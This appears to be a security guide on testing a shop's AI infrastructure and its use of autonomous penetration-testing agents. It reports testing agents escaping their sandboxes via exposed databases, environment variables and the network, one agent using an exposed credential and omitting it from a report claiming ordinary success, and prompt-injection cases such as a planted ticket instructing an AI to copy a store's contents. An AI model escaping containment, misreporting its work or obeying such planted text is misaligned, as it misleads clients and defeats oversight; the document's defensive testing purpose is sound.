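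The agent also needs a safe place to run. Czarniak recommends an isolated container with few privileges, so that a mistaken or hijacked agent can do little damage. Agents escaped the challenge in both sets of website tests. Wiz Research and Irregular had accidentally left open a database of information about the running agents, and an agent took the answer from it. Koyalwar saw agents escape through environment variables, the network and the file system. The agent's container should therefore hold none of the shop's own keys or files and have no connection to the software that controls the agent.

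Czarniak also advises giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, tied to a responsible person and limited to the task. But a testing agent is also meant to find other people's credentials, which may have much broader permissions. The harness should pause and require a person's approval before the agent uses one of these, changes data, sends email or moves to a new machine. To avoid the mistaken approval in the experiment, the harness should compare each proposed target with the scope before requesting approval.

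Attackers can also target the agent through the system it is testing. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) points out that the target is an untrusted source of information. A real attacker could plant a customer ticket in the shop's document store with hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to copy the store's contents elsewhere. Czarniak recommends that people red-team the agent before it is used. The shop could do this by planting a similar ticket in the replica.

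Testers need logs that the agent doesn't write. In one of Koyalwar's runs, the agent found an exposed credential, used it to get the answer and left it out of its final report, which described an ordinary success. In a real test, a client relying on that report would not have learned about the credential. The harness should record every command and reply, and each finding should link to the entries that prove it. Some commercial providers release only a summary of their model's reasoning, which makes the record of commands more important.

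If an outside company runs the agent's model, that company receives every command and result, including a list of the shop's unfixed flaws. Czarniak recommends an agreement under which the provider retains no data. Britain's NCSC says users should also find out where a hosted model runs and which country's laws apply, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Czarniak also advises against letting agents see any personal data. The shop's customer tickets contain a lot of it, so an agent that uses an outside model should work only with invented tickets on the replica.

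CREST's proposals for testers who use AI were not yet binding in May 2026. Its roundtable suggested nine principles, including accountability, transparency, validation, data control and secure development, and CREST plans to develop standards from emerging good practice. Until those standards exist, the shop can use its contract to require the firm to state which tasks it gives to AI, who checks the results, where the data goes and who pays if an agent causes damage. These questions are unlikely to surprise the firm, since 85% of the providers in CREST's survey expected clients to ask about AI.

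### A division of labour for the shop

Autonomous agents are safest to use on source code, before the exercise starts. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a series of UK government hackathons in which teams from nine public organisations spent a month using AI models to examine the government's public code. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some of the flaws were critical, but existing safeguards already covered others.

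One team ran each set of code through six AI stages. Each stage after the first challenged the previous stage's results, and a person then checked every line of the final results. The Coordination Centre concluded that this kind of structure mattered more than the choice of model. It also found that agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them.

The shop's gateway is open source, so an agent can study it without alerting the defenders or seeing customer data. For the live system, the shop should put people in charge of testing until the final day.

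| Work | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the gateway's public code | Autonomous agents, before the exercise | Silent and involves no customer data |
| Try every API endpoint and repeat prompt injections on the replica | Autonomous agents | Repetitive work with clear results |
| Attack production from a customer account for 72 hours | Two testers, one of whom works without AI on the first day | Quiet, and less likely to follow a single route |
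| Attack from the gateway for the first 48 hours | The same testers, guiding an agent | Tests whether defenders notice a careful intruder |
| Attack from the gateway for the last 24 hours, including a night | An autonomous agent, with a tester watching | Tests the response to a fast, noisy intruder |
| Examine real customer tickets and the rules for refunds | Testers without an outside model | Personal data and unwritten business rules |
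| Confirm and rate each finding | A person who didn't run the agent | Agents report false or exaggerated findings |

In production, the agent uses an open-weight model on the testers' own machines, which keeps any customer data it comes across away from an outside provider. This may mean using a weaker model than the best available. The code search doesn't have this problem and can use the strongest model the firm is approved to use. Approval isn't guaranteed, though, and Koyalwar couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models even after going through the company's verification process.

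People will be the main expense. GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, so the shop's $5,000 model budget would pay for nearly 30 of them.

The shop should give autonomous agents more of the live work if tests begin to show that they reach internal systems about as often as guided agents using the same model, avoid detection on a network with active defenders, and rarely try to leave their scope. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy suggests that the strongest models may already be close to meeting the first condition. There is much less evidence on the other two, and GPT-6 Astra's weak results on Irregular's evasion tasks are a reason for caution.

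*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) argues that published benchmarks offer limited guidance on which agent will do best against real targets, and proposes repeated runs because an agent's results vary. The shop could test the agent itself by planting ten flaws in its replica, running the agent five times and counting the flaws it finds, its false reports and the requests that the proxy blocks. If the proxy blocks dozens of requests, the agent should stay on the replica, however many flaws it finds.

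## Testing the servers, gateways and credentials around a model

An attacker who starts outside the shop's network usually reaches any internet-facing address first, then the gateway, the inference server, the machine it runs on, and the credentials for the cloud account. Tampered packages and model files don't follow this order because the shop installs them itself.

| Part | Main test | The shop passes if | What commonly fails | What limits the damage |
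|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed interfaces | Compare every service that answers with the inventory | Only the front end answers from outside | Forgotten test installations and management pages | A firewall that blocks everything not on a list |
| Gateway | Try default, invalid and ordinary users' keys on every function | Each key opens only what it should | A second login path with weaker checks | Administrative functions on a private network |
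| Inference server and cache | Try to connect from every other application | Only the gateway gets through | Internal channels without a login | Network rules between applications; programs without root privileges |
| Containers and graphics processors | Try to reach another user's files or cached data | Every attempt fails | Outdated container software and shared caches | Separate machines for sensitive work |
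| Stored credentials | Search files, settings, logs and memory | Every key has narrow powers and the shop can revoke it quickly | Permanent keys that several systems share | Spending limits and short-lived keys |
| Cloud account | List what the gateway's cloud permissions allow | They cover only what the gateway needs | Permissions for every region or service | Narrow permissions and alerts on unusual use |
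| Packages and model files | Try to install altered copies on the replica | The installation stops | Automatic updates to the newest version | Fixed versions and checksums |

### Exposed interfaces

Testers scan the shop's internet addresses, compare the services that answer with the inventory, and repeat the scan from inside the cluster. Scans can find exposed services that the settings don't reveal. For example, *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source flaws, describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used inference server. An operator could give one of vLLM's internal services a private address, but a component from the PyTorch machine learning library still listened on all the machine's network interfaces. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional, so vLLM's developers had to work around it.

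Attackers are likely to find a forgotten test installation quickly. Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. The criminals searched for open AI services, checked that they worked and made money from the access. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* advises companies to treat any AI service on the internet without a login as already compromised. If testers find one, the control group should have it checked for real intruders before the exercise continues.

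### The LiteLLM gateway

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, attacked LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to more than 100 model providers. LiteLLM runs in about a third of the cloud environments Wiz has data on.

The researchers scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 295 of them, or 9.6%, either accepted the default master key, which gives administrator access, or required no login. An attacker with a scanner could therefore easily find hundreds of open gateways. Some of these may be abandoned trials or other researchers' decoys, so the figure doesn't measure how many businesses are this careless.

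The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker with stolen access to a gateway could do more than run models at the owner's expense, such as take over the server and its cloud account. They used the coding agent Claude Code to search LiteLLM's public source code for features that execute user input, and found weaknesses in three of them.

The first was the login for MCP tools, which was separate from the gateway's main login. It accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub. If a token failed the check for a LiteLLM key, the software treated it as a token for an outside service and let the request through, even if the token was a single letter. The visitor could then use any tool that the operator had opened to all users, which might include a database or a code repository. The researchers confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways.

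The second feature lets administrators write their own filters for prompts and answers. LiteLLM ran the filter's code as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system, so an administrator could run any command on the server. Outsiders could do the same if the gateway had no login, because it then treated every visitor as an administrator, or if it used the default key and they tried that key.

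The third feature forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. Cloud machines commonly collect temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. An attacker with administrator access could make the gateway request those credentials and pass them back.

A stranger on the internet could therefore reach the cloud account in three steps: use the default key, become an administrator, and have the gateway fetch the credentials. The flaw in the MCP login was a separate way in, but on its own it wouldn't have led to the cloud account by this route because it gave access only to tools and not to the administrator's functions.

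LiteLLM has fixed the MCP login and the filters, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends installing version 1.84.0 or later. But upgrading doesn't change the forwarding feature, which doesn't count as a vulnerability, and it may not replace a default key. A scan that checks only version numbers would pass a gateway that a stranger could still use to reach the cloud account. The shop's testers should try the default key and, from an administrator account on the replica, try to make the gateway forward a request to an internal address.

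Other research on LiteLLM suggests two more tests. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) found that a setting meant to keep the gateway working without its database could give a visitor administrator access when the database failed. Testers can disconnect the replica's database and send an invalid key, which the gateway should refuse. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how an ordinary user could become an administrator and then run code. Testers should use an ordinary employee's key to try every administrative function, including changing that employee's own role.

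### What attackers do with a gateway

For 90 days, Wiz also ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow and other AI software. Attackers used the MCP login flaw to find out which models were available. They also exploited a LiteLLM function that tests a new tool by running a command the user supplies. The function is meant to require a login, but attackers can bypass it by also exploiting a flaw in Starlette, a web framework. Outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to this combination.

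In one attack, the command installed a cryptocurrency miner. It then returned the reply a working tool would give, so the test appeared to succeed, and deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory. On the Langflow honeypot, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

The attackers knew LiteLLM well enough to read its master key from the running program's memory, since the key wasn't in any file on the server. They also asked the model to name itself, which helped them decide whether the access was worth stealing. The shop's testers should search memory too, because if they search only the disk, they could wrongly conclude that the gateway exposes no keys.

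Honeypots show what attackers try, but they are easy targets by design and have no real business data to steal. Microsoft (2026) reports attacks on real victims. At one, attackers collected secrets from a LiteLLM gateway, copied data from its database, installed a miner and set up ways to return. Microsoft thinks they probably got in through the same combination of flaws.

Another victim ran RAGFlow, a retrieval system. The attacker appears to have explored the victim's internal network, then returned several days later, ran code and modified the part of the software that handles credentials for models. Such an intruder could probably steal a replacement key as soon as somebody entered it, so a company in this situation should revoke the old key at once but rebuild the server before giving it a new one.

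Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers began targeting a flaw in LiteLLM's custom filters within days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. Zenity's sensors recorded nearly 10,000 attempts against AI systems. The flaw that Wiz reported in September was in the same feature. In October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will provide fixes for the most severe flaws before they become public, so that attackers can't study them first. Companies that run LiteLLM should find out whether they will get the early fixes.

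### Internal services that trust their network

When a model processes a long prompt, it computes intermediate values that it can reuse if the same text appears again. LMCache is open-source software that stores these values for inference servers such as vLLM. When several servers share one cache, LMCache runs as a separate program and the servers send it messages over the network.

On 7 October 2026, the software security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in the LMCache cache server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server accepted messages without a login. One type of message used pickle, a Python format that can run code when it is unpacked, and LMCache unpacked the message before checking its type. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore take it over with a single message.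 In the official container images, the attacker's code would run as root.

By default, LMCache listened only to programs on its own machine. But a cache shared by several machines has to listen on the network. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, which manages clusters of machines, set it to listen on every network connection. JFrog scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 for servers that other machines can reach.

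No fix was available when JFrog published its findings, but one had appeared by 16 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data. The example now listens only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root.

Installing that version may not be enough. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws published on the same day. They affect versions up to 0.5.5, and the listing doesn't show a patch for any of them. One lets a stranger run scripts through a management interface, and another lets a stranger read the credentials in the server's environment variables. Testers should check whether these interfaces respond, whatever version number the software reports.

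The same mistake has appeared in other inference software. Cyberwarzone reports that the security company Oligo found unsafe unpacking code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and that developers had copied it from one project to another. Orca Security found similar flaws in SGLang, another inference server, in 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), vLLM's developers decline to fix a channel with this kind of flaw in an old engine that is off by default, and tell users to rely on a secure network instead.

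That was a reasonable decision for a rarely used feature, but it makes the operator responsible for securing the network. The shop's inference server shares a cluster with its website, so an attacker who breaks into the website is already inside the "secure network" and can use any internal service that doesn't require a login.

The shop's testers therefore try to connect to the inference server and any cache from every other application on the cluster. A successful connection is already a finding, so they don't need to send anything dangerous in production. They can confirm the consequences on the replica by sending a message that only creates an empty file. Network rules reduce the number of machines that can attack the cache, but any machine still allowed to connect can exploit the flaw. Running the cache without root privileges limits what an attacker can do after exploiting it.

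Network rules also don't stop attacks that arrive in ordinary requests. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a vLLM flaw, fixed in version 0.14.1, that let an attacker take over the server with a malicious media file. The gateway would have passed the file on. The shop's assistant needs only text, so the gateway should reject images, audio and video, and testers should send some to check that it does.

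### Attacks that exhaust memory

An attacker can also take an inference server offline by making it run out of memory. vLLM's audio transcription function limits uploads to 25 MB by default, but the limit applied to the compressed file, and the server didn't check how large the audio would become. Corgea's *vLLM* reports that a 25 MB file expanded to about 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times its size. A few such files could fill the memory of a large server.

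Other vLLM flaws had similar causes. *CVE-2026-55646 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes versions that read a whole upload into memory before checking its size. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5497* describes a flaw that let an attacker send thousands of video frames in one ordinary chat request without logging in. Limiting the number of requests wouldn't have helped much against any of these flaws, because a single request could do the damage.

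Cloud hosts restrict denial-of-service tests even on a replica, so the shop's testers run a copy of the inference server on their own machine. They give it little memory and send one file that expands to slightly more than that memory can hold. The server passes if it rejects the file and keeps answering other requests. If it crashes, the testers record how long it takes to restart and what happens to the requests that would have come from customers.

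The shop can limit the damage by setting a maximum expanded size, giving each server process its own memory limit and running a second copy of the server. The second copy helps only if the gateway doesn't immediately send it the same file.

### Containers, graphics processors and other customers

All the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system. If a program escapes from its container, it may be able to reach everything else on that machine, including other companies' data if several customers rent space on it.

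Graphics processors require additional software, which can have security flaws. In July 2025, Wiz researchers disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. The flaw let a malicious container take full control of the machine it ran on. The host's systems are out of scope, so the report should list this layer as untested unless the host provides test results. The shop should also ask which version of the toolkit the host runs and whether other customers share its processors.

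Customers can also interfere with each other without escaping from a container. One of the October LMCache flaws let anyone who could reach the management interface change how much cache space each customer got. This could push other customers' data out of the cache, which would slow their service but wouldn't reveal their conversations. A GitHub user alleged that strangers could read other customers' cached data, but LMCache's developers hadn't confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it.

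The shop tests this kind of isolation by creating two test customers on the replica. The first sends a long prompt containing a made-up phrase. The second tries to read, change and delete the first customer's cached data. It then sends the same prompt and times the answer. If the answer comes back unusually fast, the second customer may be able to infer that somebody else had already sent that text. Separate caches prevent this but use more memory and processor time, so the shop might reserve them for conversations that contain personal data.

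### Stored credentials and the cloud account

At least nine companies that run platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and reports of three more had appeared by 3 November. Read and McCarthy (2026) found in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* that the attackers looked for environment variables, especially those that held keys to AI models. One platform, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

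Read and McCarthy also followed two business-customer keys that thieves stole from one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody had tested each key with a request from a home internet address. For the next few days, an automated check used each key 14 to 120 times a day to confirm that it still worked.

On the fourth day, the thieves used one of the keys to check which models it could reach and what their usage limits were. They then made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before somebody disabled the key, and about 90% of the requests succeeded. The key worked in every region where the cloud company offered the models. The thieves avoided most of the usage limits by spreading their requests across these regions, and the limits blocked only about 6% of the requests.

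The researchers chose these two cases as examples, so other thieves may behave differently. But the cases show why an alarm based only on the number of requests can come too late. It would probably have missed the first four days, when there were few requests. An alarm for a known key used from an unfamiliar address could have caught the first request. When the shop's testers find a provider key, they should make their one permitted request from an address outside the shop and see whether anybody reacts.

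Attackers can also obtain cloud credentials without breaking into the server that uses them. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in August 2026 attackers exploited a critical flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects. Much like LiteLLM's forwarding feature, the flaw let them send requests from the server to internal addresses and extract secrets.

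The testers check whether code on the gateway can obtain cloud credentials and, if so, list what those credentials allow. The shop's gateway uses separate keys for its outside models, so it probably doesn't need any cloud permissions. In that case, the gateway passes if the testers find that it has none. If the shop later lets the gateway use models through its cloud account, it should limit that permission to named models and regions and set a daily spending limit.

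### Packages and model files

In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python packages. The added code stole credentials from machines that installed those versions. Read and McCarthy report that Lightning AI, one of the platforms that disclosed a breach in October, had also suffered an earlier supply chain attack, though the two incidents may be unrelated.

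A tampered package can bypass every test described so far, because the company installs it inside its own network and gives it whatever access the real package had. The shop's testers alter a copy of one package and one byte of the model's weights, then try to install both on the replica. The installation should stop because the files no longer match the checksums, which are short codes computed from the approved files. Testers should also check the model's file format, because files that use pickle can run code when the server loads them. Formats such as safetensors hold only data.

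Checksums don't help if the official release was malicious when the shop approved it. The shop could wait a week before installing new versions, in the hope that somebody else discovers the problem first. But that leaves known flaws open, and a week is too long if attackers can write exploits in hours. A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes quickly, after testing them on a replica that has no real credentials and can't connect to the internet.

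### An assumed breach of the gateway

The second 72 hours of the shop's exercise begin with the testers running code on the live gateway. They first find out what it can reach. The gateway needs to connect to the inference server, its own database, the log system and the two outside providers, so the testers try every other system in the inventory, including the document store, the refund tool, the website and the sales data. Any connection that succeeds is a finding, and the testers may use it to pursue one of their two goals.

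The testers set their tools to record only conversations from their own test accounts, so they wouldn't see those of real customers. This still proves that an intruder could read or change messages.

Next, the testers search the gateway's files, settings, database, logs and memory for credentials. For each one, they record where they found it, what it gives access to and which other systems use it. The shop can't safely revoke a shared password until it knows which systems will stop working.

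Finally, the shop measures how fast it can revoke each credential, from when somebody decides to revoke it until the testers' next attempt to use it fails. The testers need to try it because an administrator's screen may show that a key is gone while copies of it still work. During the first 48 hours, the head of the platform team can present the change as routine to avoid alerting the defenders, so the test measures only the technical work. During the noisy attack on the last day, the shop also measures how long the defenders take to notice the attack and decide to revoke the credential.

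The shop sets a limit of 30 minutes at any hour of the day, because the thieves in October had tested their stolen keys within that time. Suppose it gets these results:

| Credential on the gateway | What it opens | Time to revoke | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider's key | Outside model, with a daily spending limit | 12 minutes | None |
| Second provider's key | Outside model, with no spending limit | 3 hours | Only one employee could log in to the provider's account, and that person was asleep |
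| Database password | Gateway settings and employees' keys | 40 minutes | The sales reports used the same password and stopped working |
| Temporary cloud credentials | All the shop's stored files | 55 minutes | They worked until they expired, although the shop had removed the gateway's permissions |

The second provider's key is the most urgent problem. In the case that Read and McCarthy describe, the thieves made about 24,000 successful requests an hour. At that rate, someone who stole the shop's key could make 72,000 requests in three hours, all at the shop's expense. The shop can give two more employees access to the provider's account and set a spending limit the same day. The database also needs a separate password for the sales reports, which may take longer to set up.

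The cloud credentials could do more damage because the stored files may include customers' records. Revoking the credentials faster would help, but an intruder can copy many files in a few minutes. The shop should remove all of the gateway's cloud permissions, then repeat the test to confirm that the gateway still works and that code running on it can no longer obtain the credentials.

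## Testing document retrieval, tools and agent permissions

A customer may be able to get customer records just by asking the assistant, while an intruder on the gateway has to search for them. The assistant fetches documents and uses tools on the customer's behalf, so the shop relies on access controls to limit what each customer can see and do. Testers should attack each control without the model, then test the whole path with the model included.

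The direct test matters because a model's reply can hide a broken control. Suppose the shop's search returns another customer's ticket and the model declines to discuss it. A tester who sees only the chat would record a pass. Under the OWASP AI Exchange's rules, the search has failed because the ticket has already crossed the trust boundary. The ticket is now in the model's input and probably in the logs, and the model may reveal it in response to a differently worded question.

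Even strong models don't follow access rules reliably enough to replace an access check. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) includes 12 tasks in which an agent must establish that it may read a record before opening it. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86.1% of the time unaided and every time with a checklist, but a prompt injection could put competing instructions in the same input as the checklist.

Testing the whole path can reveal working controls that the assistant bypasses. For example, the search may correctly refuse a customer's login, but the assistant may run every search with an administrator's login.

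### Who can retrieve which document

Search software ranks documents by relevance, regardless of whether the user is allowed to see them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested the effect of this using three invented departments that shared a store of 300 documents. They sent 300 queries in which a user from one department looked for another's documents. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did.

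They also tried 90 prompt injections. Without the check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden text, and with it none did. The ordinary queries leaked more often, so testers can find this flaw without a clever prompt. Real document stores may leak less, because the invented documents were designed to overlap in topic.

The shop's testers give each of two test customers a ticket containing a different made-up phrase. They query the search service directly as each customer and look for the other's phrase, then repeat the search without logging in. Escape's *LLM security testing* points out that a test with only one identity can't show whether one user can reach another's data.

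Many systems search first, then remove forbidden results before they reach the model. OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes this approach as the most common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it the weakest of three options because the store has already released the forbidden text and only the filter keeps it from the model. The stronger options are to filter during the search or to keep sensitive documents in a separate store.

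Filtering after the search prevented leaks in Arceo and Narsing's tests, but searches of large stores returned almost nothing useful. The search fetched a fixed number of passages, and most came from other departments' documents. It found all the relevant passages in a store of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000. Testers should therefore use a store of realistic size and check that customers can still find their own tickets. Filtering after the search also doesn't stop an intruder on the gateway who can query the store directly.

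All these filters depend on correct labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and found that claims of zero leakage almost always rested on fragile assumptions, such as perfect permission labels. Some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. The shop's testers remove the customer label from one test ticket, which the search should then hide from every customer. They also put the wrong customer's label on another ticket. The search can't detect that mistake, so the shop needs to compare the labels regularly with its ticket system.

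### Intake, forged labels and deletion

Before the store can index a document, intake software has to open it and extract the text. This software can have the same flaws as any other file reader, as Microsoft's video product did. If customers can attach PDFs to tickets, testers use the replica to submit damaged and oversized files, and one that links to a server they control. The intake software should reject the bad files without delaying other documents, and it should never contact the server.

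Testers plant documents through routes an attacker could use, such as a ticket or a wiki edit. Pasting the text straight into the prompt would leave the intake and search software untested. Testers confirm that a planted document appears in search results before testing whether the model acts on it. They should also try realistic questions that match the document only loosely, because the search may return it even when other documents match better.

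Access checks alone can't stop prompt injection through retrieved documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a document a user is allowed to read can still contain an attacker's instructions.

An attacker may also try to make a document look official. Testers submit two tickets with the same body text, but give one a heading and sender name that imitate the shop's refund policy. The imitation should not rank higher, the model should not rely on it more, and the application should mark both tickets as customers' text.

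The testers delete one ticket, correct a second and restrict access to a third. They then repeat searches that found these tickets earlier, since a cache may still hold the old results.

Deleted material can also remain in storage after searches stop returning it. Retrieval systems usually store each passage as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database. The database's normal interface no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from the index file.

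They then used software that turns vectors back into approximate text. It recovered 25.5% of people's names from 98 deleted biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. An attacker would also need access to the database's files or a backup. The shop's testers should still check the replica's index file after a deletion. If the vector remains, the shop can rebuild the index and set a date for destroying old backups.

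### Forged tool calls

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can limit an agent's permissions. The shop's testers send forged requests at each level, without involving the model.

| Level | Request to try | The shop passes if |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Call an administrative tool that the assistant doesn't need | The tool is unavailable |
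| Each call | Request a refund during a chat about delivery times | The service asks the customer to confirm |
| Values in the call | Refund another customer's order; split a large refund into several below $50; email an address that isn't on the account | The service rejects all three |
| Returned data | Look up the test customer's own order | The reply leaves out card details and staff notes |
| Delegation | Request a refund with the credential of an agent that may only look up orders | The service rejects it |

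The refund service should identify the customer from the login, never from the model. To check this, testers log in as one customer and put another customer's account number in the request.

A request can pass these checks and still be wrong. *AGENTCAP* (2026) explains that an injection can redirect an agent that already has permission, so it doesn't have to break an access check. At the shop, it could trigger a $40 refund on the customer's own order even though the customer kept the goods, and the ownership and amount checks would both allow it. The service also needs a rule for when a refund is due, such as after a recorded return or a lost parcel.

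### MCP servers as ordinary software

An MCP server may have flaws that let an attacker bypass these checks. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report, including SQL injection and ways to make a server contact internal cloud addresses. 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access. Some of these may have used another kind of login or been public on purpose, so the figure may overstate how many were left open through carelessness.

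*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 publicly recorded MCP flaws as of February. Most were familiar software flaws that let attackers inject commands, read files outside a permitted folder or run code remotely.

Escape, a security company, built a deliberately vulnerable server that shows why testers should separate the server's flaws from the model's. A planted note contained an instruction to open a secret file outside the permitted folder, and the secret leaked in about seven of ten runs. The model's behaviour varied, but whenever it called the tool, the server exposed the file because it didn't check whether the file was in the permitted folder. Adding that check would have fixed the flaw, whereas a better prompt might have made leaks less frequent.

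The model also reads the tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies, and may treat them as instructions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) discusses servers that change their behaviour after gaining users' trust. Escape recounts one case in which an email package called postmark-mcp began secretly copying outgoing messages to an attacker in version 1.0.16. It had 1,643 downloads before its removal. On the replica, the shop's testers change the email tool's description and add a second recipient to its messages. The assistant should not load the changed tool until somebody approves it, and the mail server should reject the extra recipient.

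### Other agents, memory and human approval

Testers can't wait for a model to misbehave in every way that matters, so *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's work, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This assumption is reasonable because all 13 leading models in a contest the paper cites sometimes followed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 272,000 attacks.

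Suppose the shop adds a second agent that may only look up deliveries. Testers use its credential to request a refund, then make the agent ask the main assistant to issue one. The second attempt is more likely to succeed because the main assistant has permission to issue refunds. To block that attempt, the refund service must know which agent started the request and apply that agent's limits.

Some assistants also remember information between conversations, and this memory needs protection too. In simulations for *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), searching memories without access limits put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 model inputs. Checking permissions before ranking the memories kept forbidden items out of all 200,000 inputs tested and didn't make permitted ones harder to find. If the shop's assistant had this kind of memory, testers would save a harmless false note as one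 customer and search for it as another. They would also check whether the note influenced the first customer's later chats and whether deleting it worked.

Many companies ask a person to approve risky actions, and there are more of these to approve. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that change something, rather than only read data, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Even when a person must approve actions, hostile text can influence which permission a coding agent requests, and that permission can outlast the task, according to *From Approval to Abuse* (2026).

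Suppose the shop lets support workers approve refunds above $50. During a busy hour, testers add five improper requests, all for test orders, and count how many the workers approve. The approval screen should show the order's owner and amount from the order system, not from the model's summary. Each approval should cover only one refund. If tired workers approve the improper requests, the shop should send them fewer requests, since a reminder to be careful is unlikely to help for long.

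### One planted ticket from start to finish

The testers combine these checks in an attack on the replica, using two test customers, Ana and Ben, who each have an order. As Ana, they submit a ticket with text meant to make the assistant refund Ben's order. The shop may screen stored tickets less carefully than chat messages, where an attacker could enter the same text.

| Point in the attack | What the testers record | What counts as a failure |
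|---|---|---|
| Ana submits the ticket | Whether the store accepts it and marks it as a customer's text | The store marks it as the shop's own material |
| Ben searches the store | Whether Ana's ticket appears | It appears |
| Ana asks the assistant about a late refund | Whether the ticket reaches the model's input | None; if it doesn't arrive, this attempt hasn't tested the model |
| The model answers | Whether it requests a refund for Ben's order | It requests the refund |
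| The refund service receives the request | Whether it compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer | It issues the refund |
| The service rejects the request | Whether the log identifies the ticket and somebody gets an alert | Nobody could trace the attempt |

The ownership check in the refund service is the control that should stop this attack. The model might stop it earlier, but the shop can't count on that. The $50 limit won't help if Ben's order cost $30.

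Suppose the testers make 20 attempts. The ticket reaches the model in 16 of them, the model requests the refund in four, and the service rejects all four requests. The model's failure rate is four in 16, not four in 20, because the ticket didn't reach it in the other four attempts. The ownership check passed, but four requests are a small sample, so the testers send it dozens of forged ones, including some in which the model's request names Ben as the customer.

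If the model had never requested the refund, these forged requests would have been the only test of the ownership check. After testing on the replica, the testers repeat the attack once in production, again using two test orders, to confirm that the live service has the same check and that someone receives the alert.

### Prompts that change after each failure

The testers could fill Ana's ticket with prompts from a published list, which would catch careless mistakes. But if few of them succeed, the testers learn only that the assistant resists those prompts, which its developers may also have seen. They don't learn whether it resists an attacker whose model can revise a failed prompt hundreds of times.

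*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Only 11 of the 118 retrieval studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed let the attacker use several queries and learn from the replies. Their own experiment shows that fixed tests can miss leaks. An output filter stopped one model from copying long passages of protected text word for word, but an attacker with three adaptive queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

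Limiting the number of attempts helps less when attackers can practise elsewhere. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes attackers who refine an attack against one agent and then reuse it on another without querying the target first. The shop's model has open weights, so an attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the best prompt.

The shop's testers also let an attack model revise the ticket on the replica, using feedback on whether each version reached the assistant's input and which tool calls followed. They set the number of rounds in advance and report it with the result, since finding no successful attack in 500 rounds is much stronger evidence of security than finding none with a list of 50 prompts.

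### What permissions can limit, and what they cost

Because a persistent attacker will probably find a prompt that works, recent research has concentrated on limiting what the model can do afterwards. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Planted instructions succeeded in 25.8% of attempts without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then disguised the harmful action as one the user had already authorised, to trick the model that updates Progent's permissions. This adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6% of attempts.

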